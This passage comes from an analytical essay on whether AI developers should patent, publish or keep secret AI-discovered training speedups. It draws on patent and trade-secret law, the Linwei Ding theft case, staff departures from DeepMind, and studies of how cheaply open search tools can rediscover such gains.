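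In *Celanese International Corporation v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit held Celanese's patents on a secret manufacturing method invalid because the company had already been selling the product for more than a year before the patents' filing date of 21 September 2016. Celanese used the method in Europe to make the artificial sweetener Ace-K, which it sold in the United States. It argued that a 2011 reform had changed the law so that only a sale of the method itself would count. The judges disagreed, quoting a 1946 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". Otherwise a company could profit from a secret for years and then add a full patent term.

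If Borg placed jobs for paying cloud customers during the year or more in which Google used its scheduling rule privately, the bar might apply. According to the Federal Circuit, the bar applies to a process when its owner seeks payment from the public for carrying it out. Google could argue that its customers pay for processors and memory, not for the choice of machine, since they get the same service whichever machine runs the job.

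A challenger would reply that Ace-K is the same sweetener however Celanese makes it, and that Celanese's buyers did not ask for a particular process either. Google's rule let the company run more jobs on the same machines, which is commercial exploitation in the ordinary sense. The challenger's argument seems stronger, but neither Helsinn nor Celanese involved a computing service, so a court would have to extend the reasoning in those cases to cover one.

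The tiling heuristic may be closer to the sweetener case, because Google uses it to make Gemini and then charges people to use Gemini. The main difference is that Celanese gave buyers the sweetener itself, while Google keeps the model and sells its answers.

If running the scheduler for customers counted as a sale, the US deadline passed before the May 2025 announcement, because the rule was already in use before May 2024. In that case, unless Google had filed by the deadline, it lost no US patent rights by publishing the rule. Publishing did end Google's chance of a European patent, because publication blocks a later application there and secret use does not. Google has not linked its decision to publish to patents, so this example shows only that a long period of secret use can leave a developer with fewer patent rights to lose by publishing.

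The one-year grace period may not cover secret sales. Celanese argued that it covers only disclosures, and that a secret sale discloses nothing. The judges declined to interpret the provision because Celanese had missed the one-year limit anyway. A careful developer would therefore apply for a patent before using the speedup in any paid service. A developer that has kept a speedup secret can still publish it at any time, but may no longer be able to patent it.

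### Could the owner tell that a rival was using it?

Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. Rivals can then read the heuristic, often years before the office decides whether to grant the patent. DeepMind's application in Desjardins had been pending in the US for more than six and a half years when the review panel ruled. New chips could make a heuristic obsolete before its owner can sue for infringement.

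A patent owner must find infringers. Customers can't detect a tiling heuristic from a trained model's answers. A scheduling rule is just as hard to detect, because a cloud customer knows that a job is running but not which other machines the scheduler considered.

A patent owner can investigate a rival's kernels more easily if the rival distributes them to customers than if it keeps them in-house. If a kernel uses tiles 128 columns wide, a matrix with 256 columns fills two tiles, but one with 257 columns needs a third, and the running time may jump. An outsider could estimate the tile size by timing the kernel on matrices of many sizes. Someone with a copy of the compiled code could inspect it. Neither method works for a kernel that never leaves the rival's training cluster. The patent owner would then need a lead from a conference talk, a research paper or a former employee before it could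 bring a credible lawsuit and ask a court to order the rival to hand over its code.

A US patent also doesn't stop anyone from using the rule in a data centre abroad. US law does treat importing a product made abroad by a patented process as infringement. That provision applies to a product like a sweetener, but a patent owner could not count on it for a trained model, because the model is a file of numbers and users may receive only its answers.

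Lawyers Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications* that businesses might turn to trade secrets to protect AI innovations after Recentive. Desjardins has since made patents on training methods easier to obtain, which weakens that reason for secrecy. Infringement by rivals is still hard to detect, however, and for kernels used only in-house, that difficulty would discourage patenting even if the USPTO granted every application.

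A patent application would be more useful to outsiders than an announcement that gives only the size of the speedup, because the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to use it.

### The search method and the discovered code

Desjardins shows that DeepMind seeks patents on methods of training models. It does not show whether the company has applied for patents on AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve or FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also searched for programs. Such an application could claim the search method, the discovered code, or both.

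The search methods have obvious human inventors, because people designed them and could describe them before they ran. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which treats the search for a multiplication algorithm as a single-player game. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator in an evolutionary search. To be eligible under Recentive, patent claims on such methods would have to set out a technical improvement, not merely apply a language model to a new problem. Sterne Kessler notes that the court wanted patents to remain available for inventions that improve AI itself.

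The algorithms that AlphaTensor found are harder to patent. They are mathematical procedures, so their eligibility is doubtful unless the claim ties them to a chip, and they may lack a human inventor because a machine produced them. A patent on the search method would avoid both problems, but it would be even harder to enforce than one on a kernel, because a rival's finished code doesn't show whether an engineer, an open-source tool or a copy of AlphaEvolve wrote it.

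Because of the publication delay, a search of the patent registers can miss recent applications. Fawzi and colleagues published in October 2022, so a US application on the material they disclosed was due by October 2023 and should have become public by April 2025. An application on FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, should be public by June 2026, and one on the material in the AlphaEvolve white paper by November 2027. Until then, finding no application on AlphaEvolve would not mean that Google had filed none. Even after these dates, a search could miss some applications, because US applicants who do not file abroad can ask the office to keep an application unpublished until the patent is granted.

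A developer may also want patents to discourage lawsuits, since a rival that sues may face a countersuit. In 2013 Google pledged not to sue users, distributors or developers of open-source software over a list of its patents unless they attacked it first. OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. A patent works best as a deterrent if the rival is visibly using the invention, so a patent on a hidden tiling heuristic is a poor one. If the developer only wants to stop others from patenting the heuristic, a defensive publication is cheaper and does not require a human inventor.

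## Quiet deployment: why secrecy suits efficiency gains and how secrets escape

A developer can't easily tell which kernels its rivals run, so a kernel is easy to keep secret and a patent on one is hard to enforce. Manufacturers have long faced the same choice between patenting and secrecy for their factory methods, and economists have surveyed them about it.

### What manufacturers say about secrecy

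Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked research managers at publicly traded US manufacturers how well different methods protect the advantage a company gains from a new process or product. They received 650 replies covering 130 lines of business. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), with these average scores:

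| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time over rivals | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |

Secrecy scored higher than patents for processes and lower for products. Levin and colleagues attribute this to visibility. A company wants customers to see and buy its new product, which lets rivals study it, but it can keep a new process inside the factory.

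The managers also rated the weaknesses of process patents, and gave the highest score, 5.49 out of 7, to competitors' ability to legally "invent around" them. For example, a rival might replace a few terms in Google's scheduling formula. Managers in computers and semiconductors, the industries closest to AI hardware, rated process patents at 3.3 and 3.2, slightly below average.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh analysed a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). On average, the labs reported that secrecy had effectively protected about 51% of their process innovations, and patents about 23%. Secrecy had also moved ahead of patents for products, at 51% to 35%.

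More recently, companies in a large, nationally representative survey of US businesses from 2008 to 2015 also considered patents less important than trade secrets (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025). Only 1.4% of companies obtained patents, but those companies accounted for 87% of research spending. Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that high-tech companies and large companies make more use of every form of protection. Google is both, so it would be a mistake to infer that it relies on secrecy alone.

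None of these surveys asked AI developers about kernels. A kernel used only in-house resembles a factory process, since the developer uses it to make a model and then sells the model's answers. If anything, it is better hidden, because a factory's equipment suppliers may learn how the process works. But manufacturers did not face rivals with AI systems that could search for the same improvement in days. The scores also reflect managers' opinions of what works in their industry and do not measure how often companies use secrecy.

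Lead time scored higher than secrecy in the 1987 survey. This suggests that an AI developer may gain more from a better search system, which keeps producing new speedups, than from keeping any one speedup secret.

The surveys don't settle whether companies hide their biggest discoveries or their smallest. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) tests this on small European firms. When innovations were classed only as important or unimportant, the firms patented the important ones. With a finer measure, patenting rose with the size of the innovation but fell for the largest ones. If AI developers behave similarly, their most valuable speedups could be missing from both the patent registers and the announcements, though small European firms are weak evidence of how a company like Google behaves.

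### A simple rule for when secrecy pays

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and no developer has said that it uses one like it. A developer with a new speedup saves the same amount on its own training whether it publishes or not. That saving therefore drops out of the comparison. What matters is the advantage it keeps over rivals who don't have the speedup. Let

- *A* be the value of that advantage per year,
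- *r* the discount rate, which makes later money worth less than money now,
- *h* the yearly rate at which rivals rediscover the speedup, and
- *B* the one-off benefit of publishing, such as easier recruitment or more cloud customers.

The chance that the speedup is still secret after *t* years is e^(−ht), and discounting multiplies the value of that year's advantage by e^(−rt). Adding up A × e^(−(r + h)t) over all future years gives

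value of secrecy = A ÷ (r + h)

and the developer keeps quiet if this is more than *B*. With A = $10 million, B = $15 million and r = 10%, the choice depends on how fast rivals catch up.

| Rediscovery rate *h* | Average time until rediscovery | Value of secrecy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | $33 million | Keep quiet |
| 57% | 1.8 years | $15 million | About equal |
| 100% | 1 year | $9 million | Publish |

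A rate of 100% a year means that rivals take a year on average to find the speedup, so their chance of finding it within the first year is 63%, not 100%.

Older industries would often have been near the bottom of this table. In 74 of the 129 lines of business that Levin and colleagues report on, the typical manager thought a competitor could duplicate an ordinary unpatented process within a year. The managers were estimating the time needed to copy an innovation that a competitor had made, but a rival may never start looking for a speedup it hasn't heard of. Measured rediscovery rates for AI-found speedups would be a better guide than these estimates.

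The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, it assumes that the advantage stays the same size until someone rediscovers the speedup, but new hardware makes old optimisations obsolete, by Meta's account every 12 to 18 months. If obsolescence ends the advantage after 18 months on average, it adds about 67 percentage points to the yearly rate of loss. Even if the rediscovery rate is only 20% a year, secrecy is then worth just $10 million, which makes publishing the better choice.

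Other omissions make secrecy look worse than it is. If one of a developer's five rivals rediscovers a speedup, the developer keeps its lead over the other four unless that rival publishes it. But the rule counts all rivals as one company, so a single rediscovery ends the whole advantage. A developer can also wait a year, see whether others are catching up, and then publish, although somebody else may have taken the credit by then. The rule leaves out this option and only compares publishing now with never publishing.

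*A* is also hard to estimate. If no rival has chips that the speedup suits, *A* is close to zero and even a small benefit justifies publishing. The calculation excludes savings at universities, smaller companies and other organisations that would use the published code, unless those savings benefit the developer.

### What trade-secret law protects

In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or similar state laws. The federal law protects information that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

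A tiling heuristic can meet this definition. Unlike a patent, trade secret protection doesn't require the developer to apply to an office, name a human inventor or show that the rule is more than an abstract idea, and it lasts as long as the secret does. The developer must limit who can open the code and require staff and contractors to sign confidentiality agreements, but it can still share the code inside the company without losing protection.

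Publication ends protection for whatever it reveals. Google can no longer claim the printed scheduling rule as a trade secret, but announcing figures for the tiling heuristic left that secret intact. Careless handling can have the same effect as deliberate publication. The "Proprietary + Confidential" label on the AlphaEvolve slides on LLVM's website would do little to protect their contents now that anyone can download them. (Google may of course have approved the upload.)

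Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery, deception and breaches of a duty of confidence, but it expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. A rival that runs its own search and arrives at the same heuristic has not broken this law, even if the two programs are identical. It may use the heuristic, sell it or publish it, and publishing would end the first developer's secret. A rival may also buy a product that contains a kernel and work out how the kernel operates, unless a contract forbids it.

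A research review published by the UK government concludes that stronger trade-secret law encourages companies to invest in research but reduces later innovation and makes it harder for newcomers to enter a market. The review calls the evidence weak, so it gives little indication of how large these effects would be in AI.

### If a rival patents the same speedup

A developer's secret use of a speedup, unlike publication, generally doesn't stop another company from patenting the same speedup if it invents it independently. The developer could then be sued over code it was running first.

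In 2011, Congress broadened a defence in US patent law for companies already using an invention that someone else later patents. A company can continue to use the invention if it was using it commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the patent owner applied for the patent or published the invention, whichever came first. Internal use counts, so a kernel used only in a company's own data centres can qualify.

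Suppose a developer starts using a tiling heuristic in January 2026 and tells nobody. If a rival finds the same heuristic and applies for a patent in March 2027 without having published it, the developer has used it for 14 months and can keep using it. If the rival applies in September 2026, the developer has only eight months of use and the prior-use defence fails. The developer would then have to get the patent invalidated, pay for a licence or switch to another heuristic. A defensive publication in January would have removed this risk, which matters more when AI systems can make the same discovery within months of each other.

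The developer has to prove its earlier use with clear and convincing evidence. Deployment logs, old versions of the code and the database in which AlphaEvolve stores its programs would help.

The defence is also personal, so a company can't sell it separately from the part of the business that uses the invention, and it doesn't cover operations abroad. Britain's version has no one-year wait. It protects a company that was already using the invention, or had made serious preparations to use it, before the rival's filing date.

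### Staff who move to rivals

Levin and colleagues also asked how companies learn about a competitor's new process. Independent research scored highest for effectiveness, at 4.76 out of 7, ahead of licensing at 4.58. Hiring the competitor's research staff scored 4.02, about the same as reading publications and taking products apart. Scores varied widely by industry. In a group of 43 industries, hiring was the most effective method, at 5.1, and conversations with the innovator's employees came second, at 4.8.

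AI probably belongs with those 43 industries, because researchers change employers often and many leading companies are in California. A state law from 1872 voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a competitor for a set time. Since 2024, California has also declared such clauses void wherever the employee signed them. Courts in some other states can block a move if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets, but California courts reject that argument.

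Confidentiality agreements still bind people after they leave. A former Google engineer cannot disclose the tiling heuristic, but can use general skills learned at Google, including how to write a good evaluator for a kernel search. The line between general skill and a secret is often unclear. For example, an engineer who knows that one approach failed can steer a new employer away from it without mentioning the previous employer.

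Small discoveries are especially hard to protect from this kind of leak. An engineer could memorise a seven-line function like Google's scheduling rule. Trade-secret law covers memorised information as well as copied files, but memorising code leaves no download record that the company could show a court.

British courts enforce a non-compete clause if its length and scope are reasonable. A developer can therefore sometimes delay a London employee's move to a competitor, which it couldn't do in California. Even a six-month delay could cover much of a kernel's useful life.

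### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, including source code and knowledge of how xAI builds and runs its data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had made allegations about its former employees, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets or that they had used any at OpenAI.

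A new employer is not liable just because it hires someone who knows a secret. The old employer has to connect it to the taking or use of that secret. If the secret is a kernel, the old employer, like a patent owner, can't look inside the rival's data centre to check whether the kernel is used there, but it may have records of what the departing employee copied.

### The theft of Google's infrastructure files

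Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, left plenty of such records. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models. According to the indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text from the files into a notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those.

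While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that in November 2023 he circulated a document saying the company had experience with Google's computing platform and just needed to replicate and upgrade it. The document would have worried any developer that relies on quiet deployment, because it offered investors the design of a whole training system.

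Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents and that nobody had shown he had sold them. The jury rejected both arguments (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). Wide access inside a company therefore doesn't necessarily defeat a trade-secret claim.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He ruled that the evidence didn't prove Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

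The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

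Ding took the files before Google announced AlphaEvolve, and press accounts of the case don't mention any discovery by an AI system. But the material was the same kind as the software AlphaEvolve now improves. The uploads went on for almost a year at a company with a large security staff, so a developer can't assume it would notice the theft of a single kernel.

### Secrets that pass through another company's model

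A developer that uses another company's model to search for speedups, as Nvidia did with Claude, risks another kind of leak. Unless the developer runs the model on machines it controls, the provider, which may also be a competitor, could see part of a kernel in each prompt and a candidate improvement in each answer. The developer then relies on its contract and the provider's security to keep both confidential. No leak of this kind is publicly known.

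### Did publication limits push researchers out of DeepMind?

Zeki, the data firm that reported DeepMind's falling share of new hires, also tracked departures among the 20,900 people in its August 2026 data. Nolan reports that of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind still hires more of the people Zeki tracks than it loses, but the ratio has fallen from about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

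Where departing staff go matters for kernels because a rule for TPUs is worth most to a company that runs TPUs. Anthropic is one such company, and *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Google is selling it more than 20% of all the TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027. Some people who know Google's systems well have also left to start companies. Jeff Dean, who began the TPU programme, and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran engineer, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Nobody has reported that any of these people took confidential material with them.

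Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter publication rules "may have" weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. This is plausible, as a former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were then asked to build products. But researchers could share that complaint even if DeepMind had never held back one of their papers.

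The overlap in time doesn't show that the rules caused the fall, however, and even the timing is uncertain. The Financial Times reported the rules in April 2025, almost two years after the start of the period in which Zeki measured the fall. Nolan gives only the first and last values of the ratio, so readers can't tell whether the fall sped up after the rules changed. Managers could even have tightened the rules because they were already losing people and ideas to rivals.

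Much else changed at DeepMind during those years. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro and 60-hour weeks. In February 2025, two months before the report on publication rules, Google dropped a public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It signed a Pentagon contract in April 2026, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, said the contract triggered his resignation in June. Google disputes some of this and told Fortune that people regularly move between technology companies. Kan and colleagues blame Google's allocation of chips and its slow, bureaucratic culture.

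Anthropic's figures don't fit the claim well either. In 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, the highest ratio Nolan gives for any company, even though it is reluctant to publish capability research. But its fast growth and the prospect of a stock-market listing could easily outweigh a dislike of secrecy.

A better test would track monthly departures and compare scientists who normally publish with engineers who rarely do. If the publication rules were driving people out, departures should have risen more among the scientists than among the engineers after April 2025. Zeki's published figures don't separate the two groups. The answer would matter to developers deciding whether to keep speedups secret, because a researcher who leaves over publication limits can take knowledge to a rival and help the rival learn those secrets sooner.

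## What rivals lose and how quickly they can find the same gains

A rival that can't hire people who know a secret speedup can still search for it itself. Until it succeeds, it pays more for training than it would if the first developer had published. A single 1% saving is worth about $1 million on a $100 million training run, which would hardly decide a race between two large companies.

### How far small savings add up

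Many small savings could matter much more. If fifty independent changes each cut the remaining training time by 1%, the run takes 60.5% of the original time (0.99⁵⁰). The developer can then do as much training as it previously could with 1.65 times as many chips (1 ÷ 0.605).

Judging by Google's own figures, this would be hard to do with kernels alone. The kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up by 23% took up an estimated 5% of Gemini's training time. There can't be fifty separate kernels of that size, because they would take up more than 250% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve made every part of training 1.23 times as fast, the run would be only 18.7% shorter. Google would need between two and three rounds of such speedups, across all of training, to reach 39.5%.

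Gains also overlap. A kernel may lose time because the chip has to wait for data. Better tiles can shorten the wait, and loading the next tile during the current calculation can hide it. Each change might save 1% on its own, but the first leaves less waiting for the second to remove.

The chip's peak speed also limits how much a faster kernel can speed up training. To become 1.65 times as fast with the same amount of arithmetic, a run at 40% utilisation would have to reach 66%, and a run at 60% would have to reach 99%, which is practically impossible. This limit doesn't apply to training recipes that need less arithmetic, so a rival probably loses more when a recipe is kept secret than when a kernel is.

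### Why the same rule is worth more to a larger fleet

In a hypothetical example, a 1% speedup saves $10 million a year for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on training, and $200,000 for one that spends $20 million. Finding the speedup may cost both about the same, because engineers have to write an evaluator however many chips will run the result. If the work costs $300,000, it pays for itself within two weeks at the larger company and in a year and a half at the smaller one. The larger developer can therefore afford to look for much smaller gains. Publication would spare the smaller company the cost of the search, but the larger one would still save fifty times as much from the speedup.

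One company's rule may also fail on a rival's machines. *Metal-Sci* (2026), a benchmark of scientific kernels for Apple chips, includes an AI-found kernel that ran 2.95 times as fast as its baseline on the sizes used in the search. It ran at 0.23 times the baseline's speed on a size the search had not covered.

Rules for packing have the same weakness. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source search system and compares it with an older one, EoH, on placing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, a problem that resembles Borg's. With bins of capacity 500, CodeEvolve's best rule had an excess of at most 0.2%, against 0.6% to 2.1% for EoH's. With bins of capacity 100, CodeEvolve's rule had an excess of 3.2% to 4.2%, against 0.6% to 2.2% for EoH's, so a company with bins of that size would have done better with EoH's rule.

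### A search finds a lab's private method

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, provides the most direct evidence on rediscovery. The team had access to private code from an unnamed leading AI developer, so they could check whether a search would arrive at the same idea without being given it.

The code balances the load in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Popular experts can overload the GPUs that hold them, so a load balancer copies those experts, spreads all the experts across the GPUs, and repeats this when the traffic changes.

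DeepSeek's public load balancer takes the experts one by one and gives each to the least loaded GPU with room for it. The private version assigns them in a zigzag order. With four GPUs and eight experts whose loads run from 8 down to 1, the first four experts go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four go to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1, so every GPU has a load of 9. A program can work out all these positions at once, without a slow loop.

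Cheng and colleagues gave DeepSeek's code as a starting point to OpenEvolve, an open-source tool modelled on AlphaEvolve, and ran it with two of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite. The search took about five hours and cost less than $10. It found the zigzag and produced a faster program than the private one, with equally good balance. In the group's December follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second open tool, ShinkaEvolve, improved on that result for less than $15.

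| Load balancer | Time to rebalance, October 2025 | Time to rebalance, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's public code | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Developer's private code | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Best AI-found code | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

The private code was unlikely to be in the models' training data, so they appear to have rediscovered the zigzag independently. But the zigzag is a familiar way to pick fair teams, so the models only had to identify that it would work here.

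The result was also less reliable than it looks from the best times. In the December experiments, Cheng and colleagues tried three tools with two language models each and ran every pairing three times. Only one of the six pairings beat the human baseline on average on a combined score for balance and speed. The October paper also reports a fivefold speedup in the text but a twofold one in the summary table.

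The saving is also small, at 18 milliseconds each time the load balancer runs. If a company rebalances once a minute and everything else has to wait for the load balancer, it saves 0.03% of the time. The tests ran on a 168-line simulator, not real servers, and the task is part of inference, not training.

Cheng and colleagues also differed from an ordinary rival because they had seen the private code, so they knew before they started that a much faster load balancer was possible. Google gave rivals a similar but weaker clue when it published its 23% figure. They would not have had that clue if Google had deployed the speedup quietly.

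### Searches for $30 or less

The December paper covers ten problems in computer systems. Each search ran for 100 rounds, took one to eight hours, and cost at most $15 to $30. One search found a way to place AI models on GPUs that was 20.9% cheaper than the published method. Another search found no improvement on the cost of moving data between clouds.

The closest of these to Google's scheduling problem concerns spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal ones but can disappear at short notice. The scheduler has to use them as much as possible and still finish each job by its deadline. In October, Cheng and colleagues reported that a rule found by OpenEvolve saved an average of 7% more than the best published rule. The search took 400 rounds and cost less than $20. The new rule sometimes waits instead of taking a spot instance that will probably disappear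 before it has done much work.

On another problem, choosing the order in which a database carries out transactions, OpenEvolve started with random ordering and arrived at the best published rule. Cheng and colleagues think the language model had probably been trained on the paper that describes it. If so, the model recalled the rule rather than rediscovering it. A model can't recall a kernel that a company has kept secret, so tests on published methods may exaggerate how easily rivals would find one.

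The prices leave out people's time. Cheng and colleagues estimate that researchers take a few hours to a few days to set up a problem, which costs far more than $30 in salaries. The slides for *OpenEvolve Talk for Applied AI Summit 2025* (2025) list the need for human ingenuity in formulating the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took up 41.6% of the time spent on a research project, so the project would still take 58% as long if a search did both instantly.

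### Why circle packing says little about kernels

Developers of open tools often test them on AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One popular problem is to fit 26 circles, without overlaps, into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) beat this after trying only 150 programs, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. The tool is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. *ThetaEvolve*, which trains its language model during the search, set a record on the same problem with a small open model of 8 billion parameters. *CodeEvolve* reached 2.63598 with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, after about 900 calls that cost roughly $6 in total. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it beat AlphaEvolve after only about 400 calls, but these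 cost about $35.

CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Its wins were all by 0.06% or less, and its largest shortfall was about 8%. Assumpção and colleagues couldn't run AlphaEvolve, so they took its scores from Google's publications, and the two systems' budgets may have differed. The choice of language model also matters. When they ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B, neither reached AlphaEvolve's score for packing 26 circles.

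These results show that outsiders can build a good search system cheaply, but they are weak evidence that outsiders could find Google's kernels.

- Google published the target scores, and for many of the problems the solutions too. Nobody has published the best possible running time of a Gemini kernel.
- A rival can't search for kernels properly without the right chip, realistic input shapes and a well-tuned kernel to start from.
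- A high score may come from adjusting numbers instead of finding a new method. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, took 15 programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 tests each. In 13 cases this matched or beat the best program of the entire search.
- Success in one field may not carry over to another. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, used an open reproduction of AlphaEvolve to improve predictions of molecular properties. The score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds, and the best program came from the first generation.

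Pelleriti and colleagues also found evidence that rivals could rediscover gains. They took 36 prompts that had each led a search to a new best program and gave each one to a language model ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. A rival may therefore get much of a gain from quite different code. However, each prompt contained all the information the search had built up by then, which a rival would have to work out for itself.

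Replications on real kernels are scarce. OpenEvolve's developers report making an attention kernel 2.8 times as fast, but they started from a generic version with plenty of room for improvement. Nvidia's agent started from one of the best public kernels and gained far less in a week. Nobody appears to have published a search that reproduces Google's tiling heuristic or finds an equally good one for the same hardware, and nobody seems to have tried to rediscover the Borg rule from public workload records.

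### Google sells the search tool

Since December 2025, rivals have also been able to ask Google for access to AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria announced it as a private preview for selected cloud customers, and Google opened it to everyone on 9 July 2026. By then, Google had been using the scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found for more than two years.

Google Cloud customers can use AlphaEvolve to look for kernels. The *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists CUDA, C++ and Verilog among the languages the service accepts, so customers can use it on programs for Nvidia's GPUs and circuits for new chips.

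Klarna's doubled throughput is the customer result most relevant to AI training. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the search ran for three weeks on one of the company's largest training pipelines and tried nearly 6,000 programs. Klarna's model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models (Google DeepMind, 2026). InfoQ reports that the new code also had to give bit-for-bit identical results on every run because financial services are regulated.

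It would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve training time, as Klarna did. Klarna's engineers had probably tuned their code less heavily than Google had tuned Gemini's, so they had more to gain. Klarna tested a new program about every five minutes on average, so unless it ran many tests in parallel, each must have been a short trial rather than a full training run. Klarna has not published the code or the original speed.

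Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve with its Frontier supercomputer to improve kernels for AMD GPUs. AlphaEvolve proposed programs, and Frontier compiled, ran and checked them. The laboratory does not report a speedup figure, and Oscar Hernandez Mendoza, a computer scientist there, calls the work "an encouraging first step". Another customer, Pebble, used AlphaEvolve to improve its predictions of how fast GPUs will serve AI models, and reports that the error fell by 56%. More accurate predictions should help Pebble choose better settings, but they are not a speedup themselves.

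How much a competitor of Google can gain from AlphaEvolve depends on the contract as well as the tool. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius don't explain who owns the discovered code or whether customers may use it to train models that compete with Gemini. AI companies commonly forbid customers to build competing models with their services. If Google's terms do the same, companies like Klarna could use AlphaEvolve, but the rivals that would gain most from faster training could not. Even if the terms allowed it, a competitor might avoid AlphaEvolve to keep its code from Google, and run an open tool with an open model on its own machines instead.

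### What measures of catching up leave out

Researchers have better data on how fast developers catch up in general. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall.

The four-month lag measures the gap in what models can do, which a faster kernel doesn't change, so it doesn't show how long the advantage from a secret kernel lasts. A developer could match a competitor's test scores after four months and still pay twice as much for training. It could also catch up partly by training its model on the answers of the competitor's model, which contain no information about kernels. Because the lag is measured between public releases, it excludes the time that companies use a model internally before releasing it.

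If secret savings gave the leading developers a big and growing advantage, the gap between them and their rivals should tend to widen. A stable gap would be only weak evidence against such an advantage, because differences in spending and release timing could hide it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less computation developers need to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT could trace only a small part of this progress to improvements that help at any scale. They attributed most of it to the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with computing power.

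At Ho's rate, a 1% saving is worth about three and a half days of progress, and fifty such savings are worth nearly six months. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because neither estimate includes kernel speedups. Both count operations, whereas a better tiling heuristic lets the same operations run in less time. A company could secretly double its utilisation without changing either estimate. A secret training recipe could affect them, but only if the company released a model and outsiders knew how many operations its training took.

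### Does secrecy entrench the largest developers?

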